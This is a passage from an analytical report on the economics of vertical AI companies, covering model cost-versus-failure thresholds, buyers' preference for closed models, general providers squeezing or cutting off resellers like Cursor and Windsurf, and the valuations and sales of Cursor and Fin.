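Six months after the rollout, the merged model handled half the platform's traffic, or 116 million requests a month. It cost 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token than Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size, and scored higher (69.6 to 65.8) on a test built from the company's own requests. It did worse on long conversations and searching internal documents, and a few teams went back to larger models for complex agent work.

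T-Tech's more than 200 applications together average 45 requests a second, which is less than one request every four seconds per application. Giving each application its own model on its own chip would take more than 200 chips, most of them idle most of the time, while the shared model runs on 16 to 48. Few of the applications had enough traffic even to test a new model reliably, and T-Tech creates and retires many of them too quickly for that to change.

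Fin took the opposite approach and runs nine models of its own. It can afford this because a typed question usually passes through seven of them, which gives each one a large share of Fin's traffic. The number of specialised models a company can afford depends on how much work each will get. A firm with many small uses is usually better off with one tuned model, or a rented one if its data rules allow.

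T-Tech also released a version trained without internal data. It scored close to the deployed version on most tests, and 66.8 on the company's own. The private data therefore added less than the training method, which any company with similar skills could copy.

### When the dearer model is worth its price

A cheaper model can cost more overall if its mistakes are expensive. If L is the cost of a failed task, a model that costs c and succeeds at a rate p has an average total cost of c + (1 - p) × L. A dearer model d beats a cheaper model e when

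L > (c_d - c_e) / (p_d - p_e)

In July 2026, on the benchmark that Cursor builds from its own coding sessions, Claude Fable 5 at medium effort scored 69.8 percent and cost $8.27 per task, while Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent and cost $0.55. Fable costs $7.72 more per task and scores 6.6 percentage points higher, so it is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than about $117 ($7.72 / 0.066).

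| General model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Failure cost above which it beats Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | $117 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 70.6% | $10.81 | $139 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 | $180 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 | $347 |

For a developer who costs $100 an hour, $117 pays for about 70 minutes of work. Many failed coding tasks waste less time than that, particularly when a test catches the mistake at once, but a fault that reaches customers can cost far more. The better buy depends on the work, so the same developer might sensibly use Composer for a throwaway script and Fable for a payment system.

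The threshold is sensitive to errors in the scores, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. The threshold rises to $193 if the true gap between Composer and Fable at medium effort is four points, and falls to $86 if it is nine. GPT-5.5's lead of about one point is too small to support any firm threshold.

Using both models can be cheaper than using Fable alone. If a developer gives every task to Composer and passes only its failures to Fable at medium effort, the average cost per task is $0.55 + 0.368 × $8.27, or $3.59. The pair should solve at least as many tasks as Fable alone, as long as someone notices each failure and Fable starts afresh. The developer saves $4.68 per task, which at $100 an hour pays for less than three minutes of extra checking, so this approach suits work where automatic tests can spot the failures without a person reading every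 change.

By November, Composer was a poor choice no matter how much a failure cost, because Claude Haiku 5.5 was better and cheaper on the harder version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost $13.43 per task, and was worth choosing over Haiku if a failure cost more than about $63.

A success is worth much less in customer service. At $0.99 per resolution, a model that costs ten cents more per conversation has to resolve about ten more conversations in every hundred to cover the difference. Customer-service vendors therefore have a much stronger reason to train a cheap model than companies whose software handles contracts or medical records, where a single mistake may cost thousands of dollars.

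### Why buyers still pay more for closed models

Companies did not use cheap open-weight models heavily for most of 2025, which is surprising if those models are often good enough even without further training. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. They found that closed models processed 80 percent of the tokens and earned 96 percent of the revenue, at about six times the price of open models. In summer 2025, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost about a tenth as much, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

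Nagle and Yue estimate that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70 percent if everyone using a closed model switched whenever a better and cheaper open model was available. Their estimate that the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 is much less certain, because OpenRouter accounts for only about half a percent of that market. They note that users could have made some of these savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

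Open-weight models were also cheaper for similar quality in more recent tests. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 37 models on a graduate economics exam. Open-weight models answered 53 percent of questions correctly and closed models 52 percent, but a correct answer cost 1.4 cents with open-weight models and 3.6 cents with closed ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini at about a fifth of the price per output token.

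Nagle and Yue list possible reasons why buyers stay with closed models, but they can't tell from their data how much each one matters. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as reliability. A company that has spent months refining its prompts for one model may have to rewrite them for another. Buyers can also hold a large provider responsible when something goes wrong. Some buyers wrongly believe, for example, that a Chinese model sends data to China even when it runs on their own servers.

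Other research supports two of these explanations. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Shi, 2026) found that companies hosting the same open-weight model differ in speed, reliability and the length of text they accept, so a buyer has to assess the host as well as the model. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still put more than 90 percent of their usage through one of them, which is consistent with switching being difficult or expensive.

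Buyers seem to respond much more to price when the model stays the same than when saving money means changing models. Demirer and colleagues looked at daily price changes between hosts of the same model and found that a 10 percent cut brought slightly more than 10 percent extra usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That comparison hides much of the effect of price, because more expensive models are usually better.

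The pattern on OpenRouter has since changed. Open models' share of tokens rose to 45 percent in August 2025 and fell back to 25 percent by December, according to Demirer and colleagues. Tunguz put it at 69.1 percent in June 2026. Open models' share of spending is smaller because they are cheaper. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would have earned about 73 percent of the revenue in June with 31 percent of the tokens. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers who can switch models easily, so large companies may be moving more slowly.

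A vertical company can profit from this reluctance because its customers buy a finished product and do not choose the model inside it. Fin charges per resolution whether Claude or Apex writes the answer, so it keeps any saving until competitors force its price down. The vendor also handles the testing, hosting and retraining. A business that would hesitate to run a Chinese open-weight model itself may therefore pay for a product built on one, as Cursor's customers did with Composer 2.

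## What can general providers do to the companies built on their models?

A vertical company that rents its model buys from a supplier that can compete with it. The supplier can sell a similar product for less than the company pays for tokens, refuse to sell it tokens, enter its market, or limit what the company does with the model's answers. Coding companies have faced all of this since 2025, and most of the evidence comes from Cursor and a smaller competitor, Windsurf.

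### Selling the product for less than the tokens

Suppose a hypothetical coding assistant sells for $60 a month. Support, hosting and other costs come to $10 per customer. The tokens each customer uses cost the provider $30 to produce, but it charges other companies $100 for them.

| Seller | Subscription | Other costs | Tokens | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $60 | $10 | $30 | $20 |
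| Rival that rents the provider's model | $60 | $10 | $100 | -$50 |
| Rival with its own model | $60 | $10 | $35 | $15 |

Economists call this a price squeeze. The rival that rents the provider's model loses money whenever it pays more than $50 for tokens, however good its software is. It can avoid the squeeze by using its own model, even though that model costs $5 more to run than the provider's.

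The rival could also use its own model for most of the work and rent the provider's for the rest. To break even, it would have to move 77 percent of its usage to its own model. If it moved 69 percent, the smallest share that worker agents took in Cursor's swarm experiment, its tokens would cost about $55 and it would still lose $5 a month.

Competing with the rival also lowers the provider's own profit. The provider makes $70 on the tokens for each of the rival's customers and only $20 on each of its own, so it would earn more by supplying the rival for as long as the rival could pay. Ding's opinion essay *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* argues that a provider might compete anyway because a reseller owns the relationship with the user and can switch to another supplier's model within a day. The provider therefore accepts a low profit now to reach developers directly. Another possible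 explanation is that the provider bases its subscription price on a token cost of $30, while the reseller has to cover $100. The provider's product will then often be cheaper even if the provider doesn't intend to harm the reseller, and customers benefit.

Competition law gives companies built on these models limited protection. A dominant supplier that squeezes a rival's margins can break European Union competition law, but a regulator would probably struggle to show that any one supplier is dominant while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell strong models. In the United States, the Supreme Court rejected a price-squeeze claim in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) because the supplier had no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals.

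Cursor is the best-documented case. Garfinkle (2026) writes in *Cursor's crossroads* that Cursor in effect pays retail prices for models that Anthropic gets wholesale, and that Anthropic used this advantage to sell Claude Code at prices Cursor could not reasonably match. One of Cursor's backers told her that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business".

How much a $200 monthly Claude Code plan can cost Anthropic is disputed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays a Forbes report on Cursor's internal analysis, which estimated that a subscriber could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025. Another person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending put the figure at about $5,000 by early 2026. Alderson, in *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, replies that $5,000 is the value of the tokens at Anthropic's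 list prices, not its cost. Several companies serve Kimi K2.5 and a large Qwen model, which Alderson considers comparable in size to Claude Opus 4.6, at about a tenth of Opus's price, and presumably they don't all lose money. By that reasoning, the heaviest user costs Anthropic about $500 a month.

Alderson's correction makes Anthropic's position look healthier, but not Cursor's. If a token costs Anthropic a tenth of its list price, Anthropic covers its computing costs on a $200 plan until the customer uses $2,000 of tokens at list prices. A reseller that pays list prices covers its token costs only up to $200 of usage. Most subscribers use far less than the maximum, so Anthropic could easily make money on the average customer at a usage level where a reseller would lose money.

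Cursor limits its losses by capping the model use included in its plans. According to Amplifying (2026), which compares coding tools, Cursor's $200 plan includes $400 of model use at API prices plus a bonus, less than a tenth of the $5,000 estimated for Claude Code. Its $60 plan includes $70, so a customer who spent the whole allowance on other companies' models would cost Cursor $10 more than they paid if Cursor paid list prices, before any other costs.

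In April 2026, Anthropic also stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run outside agent software such as OpenClaw and told them to pay by usage instead, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that the company cited unsustainable demand. Agents can run all day, and a flat monthly price does not account for that much use.

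A month later Anthropic restored access but metered it separately, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The code-editor company Zed told its users that from 15 June the plans would include a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200 for outside tools, and that users would pay standard API rates for anything beyond it. If the $5,000 estimate still held, the top plan would have covered 25 times as much work in Claude Code as in Zed.

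The squeeze may already be easing in the market for business customers. Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that by May 2026 both companies were charging enterprise customers API prices, after earlier extreme discounts. If a bank pays the API price for Claude Code, a reseller with the same token costs can compete for its business. Forbes had reported that Cursor was already making a profit on business plans but losing money on individual subscriptions. Ding also expects Anthropic to raise its prices now that Cursor has a new owner. However, even a temporary squeeze can be effective, since a small company may run out of money before prices recover.

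### Refusing to supply

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models with less than a week's notice, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

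Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It could find only limited Claude capacity through other hosts, so it dropped direct access for free and trial users, who could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Windsurf had already missed out on Claude 4 at launch, while The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. Windsurf had lost its supply because of OpenAI's planned purchase, which then fell through.

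Cursor had more warning. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. As evidence, it said that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms.

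The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would withhold future models, starting with Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Nobody outside the company can check that figure, and it understates the risk. Losing 5 percent of current traffic is a small problem, but a product that lacks one of the two best models a few months later may lose customers who want a choice of models.

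OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. The agreement lets Cursor, by then called Grok Build, offer the GPT-6 models, including Astra. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and that neither side disclosed the financial terms. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor throughout by supplying their own API keys at standard prices.

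The reversal fits OpenAI's stated reason, because a company worried about copying would ask for tighter control over outputs. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) suggests a commercial motive as well. It argues that the cutoff would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by removing a leading alternative way to use the same models. It notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the models.

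In the invented example, refusing to supply a rival looks like a poor decision because the provider loses $70 of profit on tokens and gains at most $20 if the customer moves to its own product. Refusal makes sense if the buyer belongs to a competitor that might learn from the outputs, or if chips are so scarce that the provider can sell the same tokens to someone else. Anthropic cited scarce computing capacity in the case of Windsurf. IDC thinks computing power may also explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it, since Anthropic has access to SpaceX's chips.

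The European Union's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider drops (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

### Selling to the same customers

A general provider can enter a field cheaply because it has already paid for the model. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and Garfinkle reports that it quickly became popular after the more capable Claude 4 models came out that May. By the start of 2026 it had more than 300,000 business customers.

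Cursor had built its reputation on an editor that helped people write code faster, while Claude Code took an instruction and made the changes on its own. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, conceded that the editor "isn't the right form factor anymore" when developers can produce ten times as much code. Cursor already had agents, which he said 95 percent of its users used, but the market associated it with the old way of working. One investor told Garfinkle that several startups in his portfolio were moving away from Cursor. All six developers and founders she asked about coding tools still used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and others.

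Providers have made smaller moves into other fields. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude for Financial Services, which connects its general model to market-data services such as FactSet and S&P. In January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced products for healthcare organisations. Anthropic also released a legal add-on for its office agent, Cowork, which consists largely of written instructions for tasks such as reviewing contracts. Days later, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal research, fell by more than a tenth in a single day. The fall is evidence of what investors feared, but it is little evidence of whether law firms switched.

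Most of the products that general providers sell to particular industries add data connections and instructions to a general model. That makes them quick to launch, but a vertical company can copy the instructions just as quickly. They are a much greater threat to companies whose product is mainly a good prompt than to companies with years of customers' records.

In customer service, Google has sold a suite of AI agents and tools for call centres since 2024. OpenAI built an agent for its own support team and published sample code for others. But in 2025 Anthropic was using Fin to answer its own customers, although it could have built an agent on its own models at cost. Presumably it decided that connecting a model to help pages, accounts and human staff was not worth its engineers' time.

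A provider that enters its customers' market also risks losing them. If it launches a legal product, for example, every legal software company that rents its model has a reason to move to another supplier. A provider with a large API business therefore has to expect to earn more from the new product than it would lose in token sales. Entering coding was worthwhile for Anthropic because the market was enormous and its own engineers were the first users.

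### Limits on using the outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. The rule targets distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. IDC notes that a product like Cursor generates a lot of data for this, and that the data is very useful because each answer belongs to a structured task such as fixing a bug or reviewing a change.

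The terms are harder to apply to a vertical company than to a rival laboratory. A model that only sorts support messages hardly competes with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's business terms have allowed customers to train classifiers on its outputs as long as they don't distribute or sell the classifiers. Several of Fin's small models are classifiers trained on a large model's labels. A model that writes answers to customers is closer to what the providers sell. What counts as competing also changes when a provider enters a new field. A legal model that competed with none of a provider's products in 2025 might compete with its legal product in 2026.

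Providers have enforced their terms mainly by cutting off access. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. One was Moonshot, which makes the base model for Cursor's Composer 2. A contract binds only those who accept it, so a company doesn't break Anthropic's terms by downloading an open-weight model, even if the model's developer broke them.

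Breaches are hard to prove because a trained model doesn't contain a list of its sources. OpenAI's case against SpaceX rested partly on what Musk said in court. The bigger danger for a vertical company is probably commercial. A large customer may ask the company to guarantee that it had the right to train its model as it did, and a company that kept poor records of its training data will struggle to do so.

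### How vertical companies defend themselves

Using several suppliers is the cheapest protection. Cursor could have survived without OpenAI because it also offered Claude, Gemini, Grok and open-weight models. But this approach only guards against losing one supplier, and Cursor's three main outside suppliers all sell competing coding tools. Ding adds that being able to swap models easily also made Cursor easy to replace.

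A company that trains its own model lowers its costs and has a model that no supplier can withdraw. By early 2026 Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model in Cursor, and The Decoder reports that it was much cheaper for the company than renting Anthropic's large models. Ding accepts that Composer worked but says that hard problems still went to Claude. A company in this position can spend less and still depend on its supplier.

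Fin reports that switching to Apex raised one large gaming customer's resolution rate from 68 to 75 percent overnight. McCabe writes that two or three years earlier he expected vertical companies to stand out through what they built around rented models. He now thinks features are becoming almost free to build and the model matters more. But Fin is still a heavy customer of Anthropic, for parts of its product and for its engineers' coding.

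Private records of outcomes help protect a vertical company because they are harder to buy than a model. An API provider sees the text that passes through, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' API data by default, and they usually can't see whether an end user came back the next day. This protection weakens once the provider has its own product in the field. Claude Code sessions can show Anthropic which changes a developer kept or discarded, the same kind of evidence Cursor used to train Composer.

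Trust and liability favour vertical companies in some fields. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. A business using such a chatbot wants a vendor that tests for these errors, keeps records of each answer and accepts part of the loss. But a promise to cover losses depends on the vendor's finances, and OpenAI or Anthropic could afford a much larger claim than most startups. A vertical company's advantage therefore has to come from making fewer mistakes and keeping better records.

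Integration into customers' work is probably the strongest defence, and it varies greatly between fields. A support agent that can issue refunds has to connect to a shop's orders, payments, rules and staff rota, and replacing it means rebuilding all those connections. A developer, however, can install a new coding agent in minutes and try it on the same files. Large companies switch tools more slowly because their contracts run for a year or more and their security teams must approve each tool, which helps explain why Cursor pushed hard into enterprise sales.

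### What economic theory predicts

McCabe's claim that providers over-serve customer service comes from Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Christensen studied the disk drive industry, where established makers kept increasing capacity for customers with large computers. Newcomers sold smaller drives that held less, and took over once those drives held enough for most buyers, who then cared more about size and price.

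The comparison fits a saturated task, but the established makers lost because they neglected the cheaper product. General providers haven't neglected their cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Christensen's later book with Michael Raynor, *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), is more useful here. They argue that while a product is not yet good enough, a company that designs its main parts together has the advantage, because it can tune each part to the others. Once the product is more than good enough, buyers accept standard parts from separate suppliers, and profits move to whichever part still limits the result. In coding, where better models still help a lot, this favours Claude Code and Codex over an editor that works with models from many providers. In simple customer service, it suggests that profits will move from general models to whatever still limits a good answer,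 such as judgement about escalation or access to a customer's order. It doesn't settle whether a company needs its own model to provide these.

David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that inventors often lose to imitators because they lack complementary assets, the things needed to sell and support an invention, such as a sales force, factories or trained service staff. When others can copy an invention, the profit goes to whoever owns these assets. The British company EMI brought the CT scanner to market but left the business within a decade, while General Electric prospered with its own version.

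Open-weight developers trail the best general models by about four months, which suggests that general models are fairly easy to imitate. If so, Teece's argument favours vertical companies with deep connections to their customers, because those connections are a complementary asset. It also counts against relying on a specialised model, because a rival with similar data can imitate that too. Computing power is another complementary asset, and Cursor had to find a partner to get enough of it.

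Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), are more worried about the providers' power. A large provider can spread its training costs over more users and uses than a small one. They describe competition among the leaders as fierce, but warn that the market could tip towards one or two of them and that providers could extend their power into the products built on their models. In the invented example, competition limits the $100 token price. If only one provider had a model good enough for the job, a vertical company without its own model would have to pay whatever that provider charged or close.

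In *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari treat the relationship between a general provider and a company building on its model as a negotiation. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then develops the model to some level, and the specialist can improve it for one field. Depending on its costs, the specialist may contribute its own improvements, sell the generalist's work without improving it, or stay out. The researchers find that the two can still reach a profitable deal when one has much higher costs than the other.

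A simpler example, again using the $60 subscription, shows how much a company's own model is worth in these negotiations. If the provider and the vertical company agree on a token price, they have $20 of profit per customer to share. Suppose that if they don't agree, the provider sells its own product and wins half the customers, for an average profit of $10 per customer, while the vertical company earns nothing because it has no model. Under John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems, they split the other $10 equally, so the provider gets $15 and the vertical company $5, which means a token price of $45.

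If the vertical company has a model that costs $35 per customer, it could win the other half of the customers without a deal and earn $7.50 on average. That leaves only $2.50 to split, so the vertical company gets $8.75 and the token price falls to $41.25. The company gains $3.75 a month per customer, or $4.5 million a year with 100,000 customers, without ever using its model. That could pay for a small training programme, but only a company large enough to negotiate its own prices can get the lower price. A startup that signs up on the provider's website pays the list price.

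## How have vertical AI companies fared so far?

In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for $3.6 billion. Cursor and Fin were the two best-known vertically integrated AI companies, and both had grown quickly, mostly while they still rented their main models from other companies.

Private companies don't have to publish accounts, so most of their known revenue figures come from company statements or leaks. Startups usually quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, or annualised revenue, which is often the latest month's revenue times twelve. When a company is growing fast, both are higher than its revenue for the past year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $10 million to $20 million over a year, the company ends with annualised revenue of $240 million but has earned about $180 million.

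### Cursor's growth and costs

Cursor's annualised revenue quadrupled in seven months, from $1 billion in November 2025, according to The Information, to a reported $4 billion in June 2026, according to ABI Research's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for US$60 Billion* (2026). The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* gives $2 billion for February and $3 billion for the end of April. More than 3,000 customers each paid at least $100,000 a year, and their payments made up at least a tenth of the April figure.

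Anthropic's Claude Code grew faster still. By Anthropic's figures, it also reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, six months after its general release, and passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Cursor therefore fell behind its main rival over the winter even though its own sales doubled. Developers' spending on coding tools was rising so fast that a company could lose market share and still grow quickly.

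That growth was expensive. The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was minus 23 percent for the quarter ending in January 2026. For every dollar customers paid, Cursor spent $1.23 serving them, and the main cost was tokens. If revenue that quarter was around $350 million, the gross loss was about $80 million, before salaries or research. The true loss on tokens may have been larger, because The Information names Cursor among startups that count part of their inference spending as marketing, which improves the gross margin but doesn't reduce the overall loss.

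Ding cites people close to Cursor who say its gross margin was slightly positive early on. Newcomer, a publication that covers venture capital, traced the biggest losses to individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily.

By April 2026 Cursor's margin was slightly positive again. The Next Web (2026) attributes this to Composer and cheaper models from other companies. It also reports that large businesses' share of revenue had risen to about 60 percent. Sacra, a private-company research firm, and Forbes both report that Cursor made money only on its business accounts.

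The shift toward business customers could explain much of the recovery by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that Cursor earns a margin of 25 percent on businesses and loses 40 percent on individuals. If businesses' share of revenue rises from 40 to 60 percent, the overall margin improves from minus 14 percent to minus 1 percent, a gain of 13 points without any change in the models it uses. Nobody outside Cursor can say how much of the remaining gain came from Composer and how much from cheaper rented models.

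The Decoder reported that about 20 researchers worked on Composer. If each cost $2 million a year, an assumed figure, the team cost $40 million a year. At April's level of sales, the recovery from minus 23 percent to about zero was worth roughly $690 million a year, so Composer would have had to produce only about 6 percent of it to cover the team's cost. Cursor hasn't published the cost of the computing power, which was probably much higher than the team's.

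### The sale to SpaceX

On 17 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported that Cursor was in advanced talks with investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Nvidia. Four days later, SpaceX announced an agreement that let it either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

In a note for the data firm PitchBook, Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, calculated that the price was 30 times Cursor's revenue. That used February's $2 billion. Because the price stayed fixed while Cursor kept growing, the multiple halved before SpaceX exercised its option:

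| Date | Annualised revenue | Value placed on Cursor | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion, in a funding round | 29 |
| Late April 2026 | $3 billion | $60 billion, SpaceX's option | 20 |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | $60 billion, SpaceX's purchase | 15 |

SpaceX exercised the option in June, four days after its stock-market debut. Franco, in *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, calls it the largest purchase of a venture-backed startup on record. SpaceX paid in shares, and its share price had jumped from $135 at the debut to $211.27, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. At the higher price, $60 billion is worth about 284 million shares instead of 444 million. The investor Bill Ackman also said that SpaceX's high valuation made Cursor much cheaper for SpaceX shareholders.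 The price therefore partly reflects investors' enthusiasm for SpaceX, and a buyer paying cash might have offered less.

SpaceX's accounts don't show how Cursor, now Grok Build, has done since the purchase closed on 14 August. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that revenue in the AI division rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. That division also leases computing capacity to Google and to Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor. If Cursor's annualised revenue was still $4 billion, it would have added about $530 million in the 48 days left in the quarter, roughly a tenth of the increase.

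### Fin's growth and sale

Fin's AI agent had close to $100 million in ARR in March 2026, according to VentureBeat, out of about $400 million for the whole company, which also sells help-desk software. The agent's ARR is consistent with another company claim, reported in *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (Deutscher, 2026), that Fin resolves more than two million queries a week. At $0.99 each, those would bring in about $103 million a year. Fin has not published its gross margin.

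Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, announced its offer for Fin, formerly Intercom, on 15 June. It expected to complete the purchase between November and January but closed the deal on 10 September (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). The price was about nine times the whole company's recurring revenue. Investors had valued Intercom at about $1.3 billion in 2018, so its value rose less than threefold in eight years, while Cursor's doubled in seven months.

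Salesforce's revenue forecast gives a rough check on Fin's size. In its August results, Salesforce (2026) added $200 million to its forecast for the year to January 2027 to cover Fin and Contentful, another company it was buying. If both purchases closed around 10 September, that is $200 million in 143 days, or about $510 million a year for the two together. This is consistent with the $400 million reported for Fin, but not with a much larger business.

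Salesforce already had a customer-service agent. When it announced the deal, Salesforce (2026) put the ARR of Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents, at $1.2 billion, about twelve times that of Fin's agent. Agentforce suits large companies that want to design their own agent, and Salesforce wanted Fin partly for smaller businesses that need something working quickly. The deal also brought in customers. Salesforce counts more than 30,000 companies and Deutscher about 12,000, perhaps because many of the companies missing from the lower count use only the help-desk software.

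Fin is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs, where it will keep serving its customers and building models, according to Salesforce's closing announcement (2026). In the same announcement, Salesforce says that Fin resolves 76 percent of queries on average.

### Companies that mostly rent or mix models

Sierra, another customer-service company, combines general models from several providers. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, co-founded it. Sierra reached $100 million in ARR in November 2025, 21 months after its launch, while Fin's agent took about three years to come close. Its record shows that a customer-service company can grow very fast without a model like Apex. This doesn't prove that Sierra's product is better, because it sells mainly to very large companies, which sign bigger contracts. Decagon, a younger rival that combines rented models with open-weight ones it has trained further,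 tripled its valuation to $4.5 billion between June 2025 and January 2026.

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is an even clearer case because it tried a specialised model early. OpenAI built it a custom version of GPT-4, trained further on American case law, and lawyers who compared it with GPT-4 preferred the custom model's answers 97 percent of the time. In 2024 Harvey published a legal benchmark on which its own system led the general models. Harvey reported that by May 2025 seven general models beat that original system, and it began to offer Anthropic's and Google's models as well as OpenAI's. Its annual recurring revenue still rose from about $75 million in April 2025 to about $190 million at the end of the year, so customers were evidently paying for more than a lead over general models. Harvey's software fits the way law firms store documents and review contracts, and Harvey had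 won large clients early.

Cognition, which makes the autonomous coding agent Devin, bought what remained of Windsurf in July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase collapsed and Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive. Devin and Windsurf together had about $155 million in ARR. Cognition rents general models and also trains its own from an open-weight base. It released one of its own, SWE-1.5, on the same day in October 2025 as Cursor released its first Composer model.

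Abridge records conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the medical notes, using both its own models and general ones. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in 2025 that Abridge had 30 percent of this market, behind Microsoft's Nuance with 33 percent and ahead of Ambience with 13 percent. Its most dangerous new competitor is Epic, which makes the records software many American hospitals use. In August 2025 Epic, which had been Abridge's partner, announced its own note-writing tool, built with Microsoft's technology. Epic can put this tool directly into the screen where doctors already work, so a better note-writing model would only partly protect Abridge.

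The ratio of valuation to recurring revenue shows how much investors or buyers paid for each company's expected growth. Most of these figures date from 2025 or early 2026, and several are based on press reports.

| Company | Main model at the time | ARR or annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Several rented | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 |
| Cognition | Rented and its own | $155 million | $10.2 billion | 66 |
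| Abridge | Its own and rented | $117 million | $5.3 billion | 45 |
| Harvey | Several rented | $190 million | $8 billion | 42 |
| Cursor, November 2025 | Rented and its own | $1 billion | $29.3 billion | 29 |
| Fin, June 2026 | Its own | $400 million | $3.6 billion | 9 |

Investors did not pay more for companies with their own models. Fin's ratio is the lowest, but three quarters of its revenue came from older software that was growing more slowly. That doesn't fully explain the low ratio, because at Harvey's ratio the AI agent alone would have been worth $4.2 billion, more than Salesforce paid for the whole company. Smaller companies also tend to have higher ratios because they have more room to grow. Valuations in private funding rounds run high because the new investors usually get protections that ordinary shareholders lack.

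### The fall in legal and software shares

Anthropic's release of a legal add-on at the end of January 2026 quickly drove down the shares of companies that sell information and software to professionals. On 3 February Thomson Reuters lost about 16 percent of its value, RELX 14 percent and the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer 13 percent. The selling spread to software, financial-data and asset-management companies, and by one press estimate they lost about $285 billion in a day.

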